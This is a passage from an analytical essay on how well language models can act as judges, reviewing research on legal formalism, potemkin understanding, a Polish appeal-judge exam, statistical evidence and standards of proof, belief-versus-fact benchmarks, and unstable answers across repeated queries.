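Ignorance of justice does not easily explain this pattern, because a model that can switch to deciding by justice must have some idea of what justice recommends. The model seems to lack judgment about how much weight to give justice, and the instruction sets that weight in advance. A human judge knows that following the law sometimes includes using the discretion it gives her. For Dworkin, the best moral justification of a rule is part of the law's content, so an instruction to follow the law and ignore justice would make little sense to him.

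In a separate project on contracts, GPT-4o's responses seemed to reflect an odd standard of justice. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, a page on Katz's research, describes experiments in which one party to a contract falls into hardship. People sometimes waived their rights and even shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and treated strict enforcement as correct both legally and morally. Many economists would agree, arguing that people need to be able to rely on contracts. But someone who knows that argument should also recognise when it is weak.

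All three models in Katz and Zamir's study date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The accident case tested something else, so GPT-5's results in it don't show whether GPT-5 would balance law and justice.

### Are the judges a good benchmark?

These results support several incompatible conclusions. Perhaps the models understand law better than judges do, since they apply it more reliably. Perhaps they apply it so reliably because they don't grasp what rules are for and can't tell when to make an exception. They may have learned from published opinions that leave out much of what influences judges. Or they may just be following the prompt.

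The Washington Post columnist Jason Willick wrote that *Judge AI* reveals either the "manifest fallibility of human judges or their superior wisdom". Posner and Saran lean towards wisdom, arguing that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength because people can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome. They add that GPT-4o decided nearly as the students did, so it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals.

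The comparison with students does not establish that GPT-4o judges badly. Judges may be better than students at assessing witnesses or foreseeing the effects of a ruling, but worse at ignoring whether they like the defendant. Similarly, experienced drivers are better than learners overall but signal less often. We would first have to know that this difference between judges and students comes from the judges' skill.

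However, judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings towards litigants, as Rachlinski notes in *Heart Versus Head* (2015). Norton and Rapoport discuss the GPT-4o experiment in an interview format in *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025). Norton, the chief judge of a federal bankruptcy court in Missouri, says that if the law and the evidence compel her to create a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it".

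Norton's account of her own method is not strong evidence of what judges do, since the judges in the war-crimes experiment also gave only legal reasons. But she says she might add a footnote explaining that she dislikes the result, and urge the higher court to reconsider its approach, which the experiments could not measure. A judge who does this follows the rule while recognizing what is wrong with it. Similarly, a model could keep the ambulance out because only the council may make exceptions, and add that the result endangers lives and the council should change the rule. If it were scored only on its ruling, this model would be classed as a formalist that had missed the problem.

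Judges' departures from the law are also not always wise. Psyche's *A lawyer’s view of irrelevant influences in the courtroom* mentions the defendant's appearance, the weather and unexpected sports results as possible influences on decisions. Wills adds the order of the evidence, which can affect even judges.

The most famous example, a 2011 study of Israeli parole boards, is poor evidence that hunger has a large effect on judges' decisions. Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end, and that the rate returned to about 65% after a food break. Many people concluded that hungry judges are harsh. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of the cases was not random, because prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. Andreas Glöckner later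 used simulations to argue that scheduling could explain much of the pattern. Favourable rulings take longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will leave mostly refusals for the end of the session. Hunger may still have some effect.

Bail decisions provide better evidence, because researchers can check what happened to the people judges released. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, discusses work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained one model to predict crime and another to predict the judges' own decisions. In their simulations, even the second model reduced crime more than the judges it was trained to predict.

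A model that imitates judges learns their usual policy and drops most of their case-by-case deviations from it. If those deviations had mostly reflected insight into individual defendants, dropping them should have made the results worse. The review concludes that human judges give too much weight to striking information and often rely on noisy signals. But software doesn't always do better. In one comparison the review describes, a widely used risk-assessment tool's recommendations were wrong more often than judges' decisions and were unnecessarily harsh about cash bail. Bail decisions also have outcomes that researchers can count, but no such count can show whether a court applied South Dakota's standard correctly.

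### The official story

University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. Posner said that models behave like formalists because they learn the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in judicial opinions, and have no access to the motives and institutional pressures behind the decisions.

A model trained only on the reasons the federal judges wrote in the war-crimes experiment would learn that judges care about precedent and policy. It could not learn that the defendant's character had made a large difference, because none of the judges wrote that down.

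Real models learn from much more than opinions, though. Their training data contains memoirs, newspaper reports about judges, decades of writing by legal realists and probably the articles on these experiments. An LLM can easily explain that a judge's sympathies may affect her ruling. But it doesn't apply this when asked to decide a case as a judge, and GPT-4o didn't apply it even when Posner and Saran asked it to predict what judges would do. Katz and Zamir had slightly more success when they asked for predictions, which suggests that the models have learned some of what opinions leave out about how judges decide.

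The official story also doesn't explain why GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 presumably learned from much the same opinions, yet it followed the law in the accident case only half the time, so reading about a doctrine is evidently not enough to apply it. Posner's explanation accounts fairly well for what the models leave out, but less well for how the best of them got everything else right.

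Whether leaving it out is a defect is also debatable. On Fuller's account, litigants can take part through argument only if the judge decides on grounds they have a chance to address. The losing party in the war-crimes appeal had no way to argue against a judge's dislike of him. If a model actually decides on the official grounds, it treats the parties as courts promise to treat them. Posner doubts that the reasons a model gives are its actual motivations, but the same doubt applies to the federal judges in the war-crimes experiment.

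### Newer models, standards and uniformity

A larger comparison suggests that language models are not purely formalist. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (September 2026) compares 26 models with human participants on 25 judgments about what is reasonable in law. Reasonableness is the most common legal standard, and it gives a decider little to apply mechanically. The models' answers generally tracked the human ones, so at least some of them can make such judgments without a firm rule.

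The language models' answers were more alike than people's, and the models occasionally treated a variable standard as a fixed rule. They also tended to favour governments and corporations more than the human participants did. A judge with this tendency may slightly but consistently disadvantage people who sue large companies, even if sympathy can't sway it.

Some models are also influenced by factors that shouldn't affect a judgment. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) reports that five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, showed a larger "virtuous victim" effect than people, meaning a tendency to see someone as morally better because another person has wronged them. Their halo effect, in which one attractive quality improves the impression of a person's other qualities, was slightly smaller than the human one. GPT-4o's indifference to a sympathetic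 defendant therefore doesn't generalise to every model or every kind of sympathy.

Uniformity causes a further problem even when no single answer is wrong. Schwartz (2026), in *The art of judging in the era of AI*, calls it "discretion flattening". Judges routinely decide questions for which the law does not dictate one answer, and AI may reduce the variety of their decisions. If sixty judges out of a hundred would let the electric scooter into the park and forty would not, higher courts eventually see good arguments for both results. A hundred copies of one model might all keep it out. Riders would be treated equally, which Katz and Zamir agree is generally a virtue, but a debatable choice would become general policy without anyone deciding to adopt it.

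### A test that could separate the explanations

Researchers could learn more by varying a rule's purpose and the instructions in the same experiment. They would need an invented rule, because legal writing often discusses whether a ban on vehicles in a park applies to ambulances, and a model may remember the usual answer. Suppose a town forbids opening the gates of a canal lock at night because, according to its records, the noise used to wake the people living beside it. The researchers write twenty versions of a case in which a boat owner opened the gates at 2 a.m. In some, the houses are empty. In others, someone on board has anything from a headache to a heart attack. The boat owner is charming in half the versions and rude in the rest.

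A model that understands the rule should respond to the empty houses and the severity of the illness, and ignore the charm. It might show this in its ruling or, like Norton, by criticizing a rule it considers binding. If it rules the same way in all twenty versions and raises no concerns about any of them, it has probably missed the rule's purpose.

The researchers should also run each version with several instructions, such as "decide this case", "apply the law" and "do justice between the parties". If the model responds to the facts only when the prompt mentions justice, obedience becomes a much more plausible explanation. GPT-4o did not weigh sympathy even when told to, so obedience can't explain everything.

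Testing the official story would require real judges to decide the same twenty versions and write reasons. They would explain some departures from the rule in those reasons, as they might with an exception for emergencies. Others, such as leniency towards the charming boat owner, would show up only in the statistics. The researchers would then use a model to predict the judges' rulings. If it predicted the open departures well but missed the hidden ones, that would support Posner's explanation. If it missed both, gaps in published opinions could not be the main reason for its errors.

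## Whether models can use the concepts they define

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that inferring understanding from exam answers can be sound for people and still fail for models. No law exam covers everything a lawyer has to know, so examiners assume that a candidate who answers the questions well understands the rest of the subject. Many people draw the same conclusion when a model passes the exam.

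### Why a short exam works on people

People tend to misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways. For example, a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight will give the wrong definition, write haikus with the same mistake, and reject correct ones. A teacher can therefore discover the problem with one well-chosen question. Someone who gave the right definition would be unlikely to then write lines of four, nine and two syllables.

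A model may be able to explain a concept correctly but fail to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues found that GPT-4o could correctly explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to use the scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and then seemed to recognise that they didn't.

To state the problem formally, they define X as the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1}, where 1 means that a string is valid and 0 that it isn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l is the set that models can have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S, drawn from X, that meets this condition:

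If f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

In words, any person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must have the right interpretation of the concept everywhere else too. A model has "potemkin understanding" when

f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f\*.

Such a model answers the keystone questions correctly but misinterprets the concept in at least one other string. Each string it gets wrong is called a "potemkin", after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

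If models and people can misunderstand a concept in the same ways (F_l = F_h), a keystone is as good a test for models as for people. If models can also misunderstand it in ways that people can't, a perfect score on the keystone doesn't guarantee that they understand it. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still get about 95% on the rest, but this doesn't tell us how well it would draft a judgment.

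*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) makes a related argument from measurement theory. Test designers fit their questions and scoring to a particular human population, so a test may not be valid outside that population, and researchers have to check whether it is.

The formal argument is correct, but it depends on having a real keystone. Many students memorise a definition for an exam and can't apply it the next day, so a definition alone isn't a keystone, and a model that defines a concept and then misuses it has failed in a way that people often do.

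### Thirty-two concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as their keystone. They asked each of seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. Of these definitions, 94.2% were correct.

Each model then had to do three kinds of task with the concepts it had defined correctly. For classification, it had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept. For generation, it had to write an instance that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity". For editing, it had to change or complete an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, such as by supplying the missing part of a haiku.

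| Model | Classifying, published rate | Classifying, share wrong | Generating, share wrong | Editing, share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
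| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The table has two columns for classifying because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on that task to calculate the "potemkin rate". A model that answers 72% of the yes-or-no questions correctly has an error rate of 0.28 and a potemkin rate of 0.56.

The potemkin rate of 0.55 is twice the proportion of questions the models got wrong after defining a concept correctly, so they got nearly three quarters right. The paper defines the rate as the proportion itself, so a reader will naturally conclude that the models got most of the questions wrong.

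Doubling the error rate for classifying corrects for random guessing, which would get half of these questions right. Without it, an error rate of 50% would look like partial understanding when it shows none. Doubling sets random guessing at 1 and puts classifying on the same range as the other tasks, where guessing almost never succeeds. In general, the adjusted rate is (1 − a)/(1 − c), where a is a model's accuracy and c is the accuracy of guessing. This is twice the error rate when c is one half and about the error rate itself when c is near zero, so it would be a mistake to halve the figures for generating and editing as well.

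The adjustment is reasonable, but the unadjusted figure should have appeared next to it. If a model either knew the answer or guessed at random, the doubled figure, 0.55, would be the share of questions on which it guessed. But a model can also apply a slightly wrong rule every time, and then the doubled figure no longer gives the share of guesses.

### Were these failures of understanding?

A 40% failure rate is high even without adjustment, but some of the tasks tested more than understanding of the concept. For Pareto optimality (an outcome is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse), a model had to build a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. A person who understood the concept could easily get this wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all the game-theory generation tasks but misclassified only 18% of the game-theory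 examples. This looks more like trouble constructing examples than ignorance of what the terms mean. The samples were also small, since each model generated only one example per concept.

The psychology examples have a different weakness, which is that their labels depend on judgment. Mancoridis and colleagues took 40 posts from r/AmIOverreacting, a Reddit forum where people describe quarrels and worries, and had three psychologists vote on whether each writer showed a given bias. In one post, a 19-year-old worries because his girlfriend is secretive about her phone, and the question is whether he is showing "naive cynicism", the assumption that other people's motives are more selfish than one's own. A model that disagrees with two of the three psychologists may have a defensible view. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with the labels 31% of the time, although it made no mistakes when generating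 or editing examples of the same biases. On game theory, where the answer follows from the numbers, DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9% of examples.

Mancoridis and colleagues considered the objection that a correct definition alone is too weak a test of understanding. They also required correct answers to classification questions, then checked whether the models that passed did well on further questions. Performance improved only modestly, so the finding against these models would still hold with a somewhat stricter initial test.

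They also considered whether people would fail the same tasks, and gave examples of mistakes that they said nobody who understood the concept would make. Some of the examples are persuasive, such as words offered as rhymes that don't rhyme. But showing that models misunderstand concepts in ways people don't requires comparing how often each makes these mistakes, and hand-picked examples can't show that. Giving the same tasks to people who had defined the concepts correctly would have been a better test. The results do show that these models often failed to use concepts correctly even when they had defined them well.

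### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept might have a wrong but consistent idea of it, or it might have several conflicting ideas. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models generate examples and non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they asked the same model whether its own text was an instance. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini about 1.5% of the time, once the doubling is undone. (The published scores are 0.64 and 0.03.)

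The high figure is fair evidence that GPT-4o's grasp of these concepts was unstable, though a person can also write a bad sonnet and recognise afterwards that it's bad. The low figure shows that not all language models have this problem. DeepSeek-R1, which like o3-mini reasons in steps before answering, contradicted itself only 2% of the time.

The other automated test starts from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. When a model answered a question correctly, the researchers had it write and answer five more on the same concept, then produce a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then graded the answers without being told which ones had the added errors. In one example, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a new question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers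 and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but it rejected that answer when grading.

The average rate was 0.62, which Mancoridis and colleagues call a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, it made a mistake in either the answer or the grading. If it approves a wrong answer that it believed was right, the test doesn't detect the mistake, so the true rate should be higher than the measured one.

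The 0.62 is also doubled, so the grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time. The argument sets a lower limit on mistakes of any kind, not on misunderstood concepts specifically. If half the answers contained planted errors, a model that approved everything would miss them all and get a rate of 1, even if it understood every concept. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 0.86 on this test but was among the more consistent models when it judged its own examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best rate on this test, 0.36, but often contradicted itself when judging its own examples. The two tests evidently measure different things, and careless grading may account for much of the 0.62.

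### A qualifying exam for Polish appeal judges

None of these 32 concepts is legal. A closer comparison is the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, such as a firm's complaint that a city wrongly rejected its bid. Experienced lawyers who want to join must pass a test of 50 multiple-choice questions, write a judgment in two hours and attend an interview. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the two written parts of the 2025 exam, under the same time limits as the human candidates. Unlike the candidates, the models could search statutes and past rulings.

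The official examiners marked the judgments. To pass, candidates need at least 50 out of 100 points and must avoid fundamental errors. Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o mark the same judgments, using the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model | Multiple choice | Judgment, marked by examiners | Judgment, marked by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 30 | 90 |
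| Bielik 2.6 (a small Polish model) | 70% | 8 | 85 |

Claude's score of 40% is misleadingly low because, under its rate limits, the team could ask it only 30 of the 50 questions. It answered 20 of those correctly.

In the judgments, all three models scored 0 out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. They cited articles that don't exist and rulings that had nothing to do with the case. According to the answer key, the contracting authority should have asked the bidder for missing documents. GPT-4.1 confused the content of the bid with its supporting documents and, in the examiners' words, "invented a problem not present in the case". Claude's order was largely correct, but its justification contradicted itself. A test that scored only outcomes would have ranked Claude's judgment well above GPT-4.1's, but the examiners cared more about the reasons and ranked Claude's lower.

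Karp and colleagues conclude that the models averaged 72% on factual correctness and under 40% on legal reasoning. They don't explain how they calculated the 72%. It matches the models' average on the 2025 multiple-choice questions in one of the search settings the team tried after the exam. It can't come from the examiners' marks for factual analysis in the judgments, which were at most 8 out of 30. If it comes from the multiple-choice questions, the comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because most questions had three options and a guesser would get about a third right. Adjusting for guessing would lower the 72% to about 58%.

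The results fit the idea that models can know rules without being able to apply them. They aren't quite potemkins, though, because nobody tested whether a model could explain the provision it misapplied. All three models failed the exam, which was designed for humans, because it required candidates to apply the law as well as answer questions about it. When a model is reported to have passed a legal exam, it therefore matters which part it passed.

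The search system was partly to blame for the poor results, because it selected legal provisions largely by similar wording and could give a model an irrelevant provision from a different statute. The team worked closely with only one legal practitioner. The examiners knew they were marking the work of machines, because confidentiality rules prevented a blind comparison. They insisted that this hadn't influenced them, since the judgments were so much worse than those of the human candidates. All three models date from 2025, so the marks are no guide to how a current model would do.

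GPT-4o gave each judgment 28 out of 30 points for legal provisions, where the Polish examiners had given 0. Its marks for language were close to the examiners' for judgments written by the two larger models. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) observes that people usually take an expert's explanation as evidence that the expert understands the subject, and warns that this habit may mislead them when the explanation comes from a machine. Even to the Polish examiners, the judgments looked legally valid at first glance, and they found the errors only on a close reading.

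### A legal version of the test

The same method could be applied to concepts that judges need. What follows is an illustration, not an existing study.

Researchers could test whether a model can use the concept of burden of proof with the case of the ambulance driver who says he was answering an emergency call when he drove into the park. Suppose the council's rule requires anyone who relies on the emergency exception to prove the emergency. The model would first define the burden of proof, then classify short rulings by whether they apply it correctly. In one ruling, the judge finds the evidence evenly balanced and lets the driver win because the council hasn't disproved the call. That ruling is wrong because it shifts the burden to the council. The model would also generate a ruling in which the driver loses although the judge doesn't think he lied, and edit one finding about the evidence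 so that the driver wins without shifting the burden. In a separate conversation, it would check its own rulings.

Impartiality would be harder to test. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties is an easy example, and any model's training data will include it. A judge who keeps interrupting one lawyer may be biased, or the lawyer may be rambling. Researchers would have to label unclear cases like this by vote, as they did with the Reddit posts, and a model that disagreed with the majority wouldn't necessarily have misunderstood impartiality.

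Law students should take the same test, to show how often people who define the burden of proof correctly also misapply it. The tasks should be used together, because success on one doesn't guarantee success on another. Models labelled judges' philosophies about as consistently as trained annotators, but that only tests classification. In the trade-secret experiment, models that could list every distinction often couldn't pick out the significant ones. A model that passed all the tasks would show the first sign of understanding, which is giving right answers on new and altered disputes. If it could also explain why the law needs a rule for evenly balanced evidence, it would show some evidence of the third sign as well.

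### Results since the benchmark

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published potemkin benchmark results for that year's models. *CORE* (2025) looked for a similar gap in mathematics, but in the opposite direction. When a model failed an exercise, the researchers asked it to describe the concept behind the exercise, and most of the descriptions were accurate. GPT-4o, for example, could state the rational root theorem, a rule for finding possible solutions of an equation, but didn't carry out the checks that the theorem requires. This rules out a missing definition as the usual cause of failure. It doesn't show much more, because a model that defines nearly everything correctly will also define most of the concepts it fails to apply.

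*KLEAR* (2026) separates knowledge from application more cleanly, using Korean questions that require the same knowledge but are increasingly difficult to apply it to. For three Korean models, failures to apply knowledge rose from 37.3% of all failures at the easiest level to 76.9% at the hardest. When the prompt supplied the necessary knowledge, seven of the eight models tested scored between 83.3% and 100% at the middle level. At the hardest level, accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%, and adding statements about how to apply the knowledge raised it by another 2.9 to 15.3 points. These models therefore do have a gap between having knowledge and applying it, but it is fairly small for the best of them.

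Results also vary with the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares whether models can say what a character in a story knows or believes with whether they can use that to answer further questions. The gap was large on one benchmark. On another, it ranged from 8.5 percentage points to slightly below zero, and on a third, a Qwen model did 7.3 points better on one kind of applied question than on questions about what the character knows or believes. If every model had only a façade of understanding, the results should not vary this much. Help in the prompt or further training also closed part of the gap, which suggests that some models fail to use knowledge they have. Litigants, however, have no way of knowing whether the model deciding their case needed help in the prompt.

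## Uncertainty, standards of proof and unstable answers

The burden of proof determines which party loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. A harder problem arises when the only evidence is a statistic that slightly favors one side. The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made this problem famous in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) with an example about a rodeo.

### The gatecrasher

At a rodeo, 1,000 people are in the seats but only 499 paid. Nobody issued tickets or watched the fence. The organisers pick a spectator, John, at random and sue him for the price of admission. Since 501 of the 1,000 did not pay, the probability that John did not pay is 0.501. The standard of proof in most civil cases is the balance of probabilities, which lawyers usually explain as "more likely than not". The case against John seems to meet this standard, yet most people think it would be wrong to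 make him pay on that figure alone.

If the organisers brought the same case against everyone, they would win all 1,000 cases, and 499 of the judgments would be wrong. They would also have collected 1,499 admission fees for 1,000 seats.

The narrow margin is only part of the problem. If only 10 people had paid, the probability would be 0.99, but many people would still hesitate to hold John liable when nobody has said anything about him. They would hesitate less if a steward, who might well be mistaken, said she saw him climb the fence. Ross, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, says a case rests on purely statistical evidence when statistics are the only support for something the claimant must prove. The steward's testimony takes the case out of that category, even if it leaves a greater chance of error than the statistics did.

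Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, argued in 1986 that the difference is causal. If John climbed the fence, his climbing caused the steward to say so. The number of people who paid has no such connection to what John in particular did. Courts do convict people on DNA matches, whose force comes from a statistic about how rare a genetic profile is. Thomson's account can allow for this, because the suspect's presence normally explains how his DNA got there.

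David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed in 2012 that evidence should be sensitive to the truth, meaning that if the claim had been false, the court would probably not have accepted it. If John had paid, the steward would probably not have reported seeing him on the fence, but the crowd figures would have been almost the same. (Cohen's numbers are an exception, because one more payer would have brought the total to 500 out of 1,000 and the case would have failed. With 400 payers, one more would not have changed the result.) Enoch and his colleagues thought sensitivity mattered to courts mainly because of incentives, since the law gives John no reason to pay if he will lose either way.

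Sensitivity can be too strict a requirement, though. Suppose a thief has an enemy who would have framed him if he hadn't stolen anything. The court would have convicted him either way, so the verdict isn't sensitive, but nobody would object to convicting him on the testimony of people who saw the theft.

Sarah Moss, another American philosopher, holds that a civil court has to know that the claim is probably true, and that a high enough probability doesn't guarantee this knowledge. The ticket money leaves open the possibility that John differs from the rest of the crowd, perhaps because he always pays, and a court that can't rule this out doesn't know that he probably cheated. *Statistical Evidence* (Krauss, 2022) classes the demand for knowledge among the reasons against statistical evidence that don't concern accuracy. The demand is controversial because a court that insists on knowledge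 may have to accept more mistakes.

Defenders of legal probabilism, who think standards of proof are thresholds of probability, make this point by counting mistakes. If the court dismisses all 1,000 claims, it wrongly lets off 501 people, which is two more mistakes than it makes by holding everyone liable. If only 10 people paid, dismissing every claim produces 990 mistakes, compared with 10 from allowing them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* calls cases like John's a key challenge for the view. One reply is that the organisers could have issued tickets or called a steward, so their failure to offer better evidence should lower the court's estimate of the probability that he didn't pay. Critics also object that it is arbitrary for a verdict to depend on a difference of 0.01 in probability. *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* answers that every theory has sharp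 cut-offs, since a tiny difference in the evidence can also separate a reasonable doubt from an unreasonable one.

Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, doubts that the example resembles litigation. Courts do not normally start with a defendant and ask whether he did some vaguely described wrong. A real claim would allege that John climbed the north fence at about two o'clock, and the number of payers is hardly evidence of that. This objection seems right about the rodeo, but the problem remains, because a claimant can specify an accident exactly and still have only a statistic about whose bus caused it.

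Philosophers have not settled this, but a judge can decide well without settling it. She does need to notice that John's case involves several kinds of doubt. Suppose the steward says she saw him on the fence but the light was poor, and the judge puts the probability at 0.6. The steward's testimony is evidence about John himself, and it may be enough in a civil court, though nowhere near enough to convict him of fraud. If a statute required spectators to prove that they had paid, John would lose even without that testimony. Suppose instead that everyone agrees a friend who worked on the gate let him in. The only doubt is then whether an employee's guest owes the price of admission. Neither the headcount nor the burden of proof can answer that, because a court has to work out what the law means even when the arguments look evenly balanced.

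If a system reported all of these situations as "60% likely to owe the money", the judge could not tell from that figure whether to hear another witness, apply the burden of proof or interpret the contract.

### What calibration can't show

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that turn out right. A model that assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 answers is well calibrated at that level if 80 are right, and overconfident if only 60 are. Calibration is useful to a court because a clerk can check the answers with low confidence first.

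But a system could be perfectly calibrated without any information about individual spectators at the rodeo. It could give each of them a 50.1% probability of being a gatecrasher, because exactly 50.1% of them are. If it entered judgment whenever the probability passed 50%, it would wrongly find against all 499 paying spectators despite its calibration. Measuring calibration also requires correct answers to compare against. For a disputed point of law, the correct answer is usually taken to be whatever the court decided, so a well-calibrated system might only be good at predicting court decisions.

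Older models were not reliably calibrated even about plain legal facts. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) found that models often accepted false premises in legal questions and did not always predict correctly when they would invent law. These findings concern only legal knowledge, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have tested whether language models treat bare statistics differently from evidence about an individual, or whether they adjust their verdicts properly when the standard of proof changes. Cohen's rodeo is too well known to serve as the test. A better experiment would use an unfamiliar dispute and replace the statistic with a witness while holding the probability constant. It would then shift the burden of proof to the other party, and raise the standard from civil to criminal,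 to test whether the verdict changes only when it should.

### Belief, knowledge and fact

Researchers have tested a more basic skill, distinguishing what someone believes from what is true. Courts need this skill constantly. A man who takes the wrong coat from a restaurant is not a thief if he honestly believed it was his, so the court may have to find both that he believed this and that he was mistaken.

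In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues built KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, and tested 15 models on it. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and the model chooses between yes, no and undeterminable. The correct answer is yes whether or not X is true. A larger version of the study, covering 24 models, appeared in November 2025. According to a Nature Asia press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models from GPT-4o (May 2024) onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one. They tended to correct the user instead.

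The same models did far better when the belief was someone else's. With "Mary believes that X", accuracy fell by only 1.6% when X was false, compared with 15.5% for older models. This reassuring result is the more relevant one for writing judgments, because a judge mostly hears about other people's beliefs. The first-person result matters more for a system that takes statements directly from litigants. If a man types "I believe the coat was mine", the system should record that he believes this, even if the coat clearly belonged to someone else.

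It is also unclear what the first-person question tests. People rarely ask someone else, "Do I believe what I just said?", so a model could reasonably guess that the user wants the claim checked. Nguyen and Salim (2026) found good evidence of this in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They put the question to 10 open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) using 18 different expressions. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

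Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction about fact-checking. Before that, the models had been right about 48.3% of false beliefs introduced by expressions such as "I believe" and "I think". Accuracy fell to 37.2% when the prompt required them to check the claim and rose to 80.7% when it forbade checking. Nguyen and Salim call the problem "task confusion", meaning that the models can report a belief but often answer a different question.

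This is a less serious problem than an inability to tell belief from fact. It is still somewhat worrying, because a large part of judging is working out which question to answer, and nobody tells a judge in advance that the truth of the claim doesn't matter. Even with the instruction, the models got about one in five false beliefs wrong. Nguyen and Salim tested no closed frontier models, so the best current systems may do better.

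### The same question, twenty times

In 2007, the Virginia Supreme Court removed Judge James Shull, who had decided a child custody matter by tossing a coin. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, compare language models to him. They took 500 US federal appeals that judges had decided two to one, and used OpenAI's o1 model to summarize each in three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They then asked three models which party should win each case, repeating each question 20 times in identical words. They set the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of each word is, to zero.

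| Model | Questions on which it changed its answer at least once | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Nobody outside the companies knows why the answers still varied at temperature zero. One possibility is that computers round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order, and a tiny difference early in a long chain of reasoning can change the conclusion.

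The middle column overstates how erratic the models usually were. A model counted as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers differed, and GPT-4o and Gemini had unusually many questions on which only a few answers differed. But 20 attempts will also miss some instability, because a model that gives the rarer answer 5% of the time has about a one in three chance of giving the same answer 20 times in a row.

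A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. In each pair, the model had weighed the interests differently. One question concerned a restriction on commercial speech, which was lawful only if it went no further than necessary. The models' answers differed on whether the restriction met this test, and so on whether to uphold it.

Most of the instability was peculiar to each model, which suggests that the closeness of the questions was not the main cause. If it had been, different models should have been unstable on the same questions. All three were unstable on 24 of the 500, when chance alone would have produced about 12, and the correlations between their stability scores were all below 0.2. However, every question in the collection had divided a panel of judges, so there were no easy ones for comparison, and a real tendency to be less stable on hard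 questions would have been difficult to detect.

Claude's consistency is no better as a sign of understanding. All the questions had split a court, yet Claude gave the same answer 20 times to almost nine in ten of them, and it agreed with the majority only slightly more often than chance. Part of the explanation may be that o1's summaries favoured one side, since the models agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time. Claude's consistent answers gave no sign that the questions were open, but nobody asked the models whether they were, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have noticed.

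### How much the advocate matters

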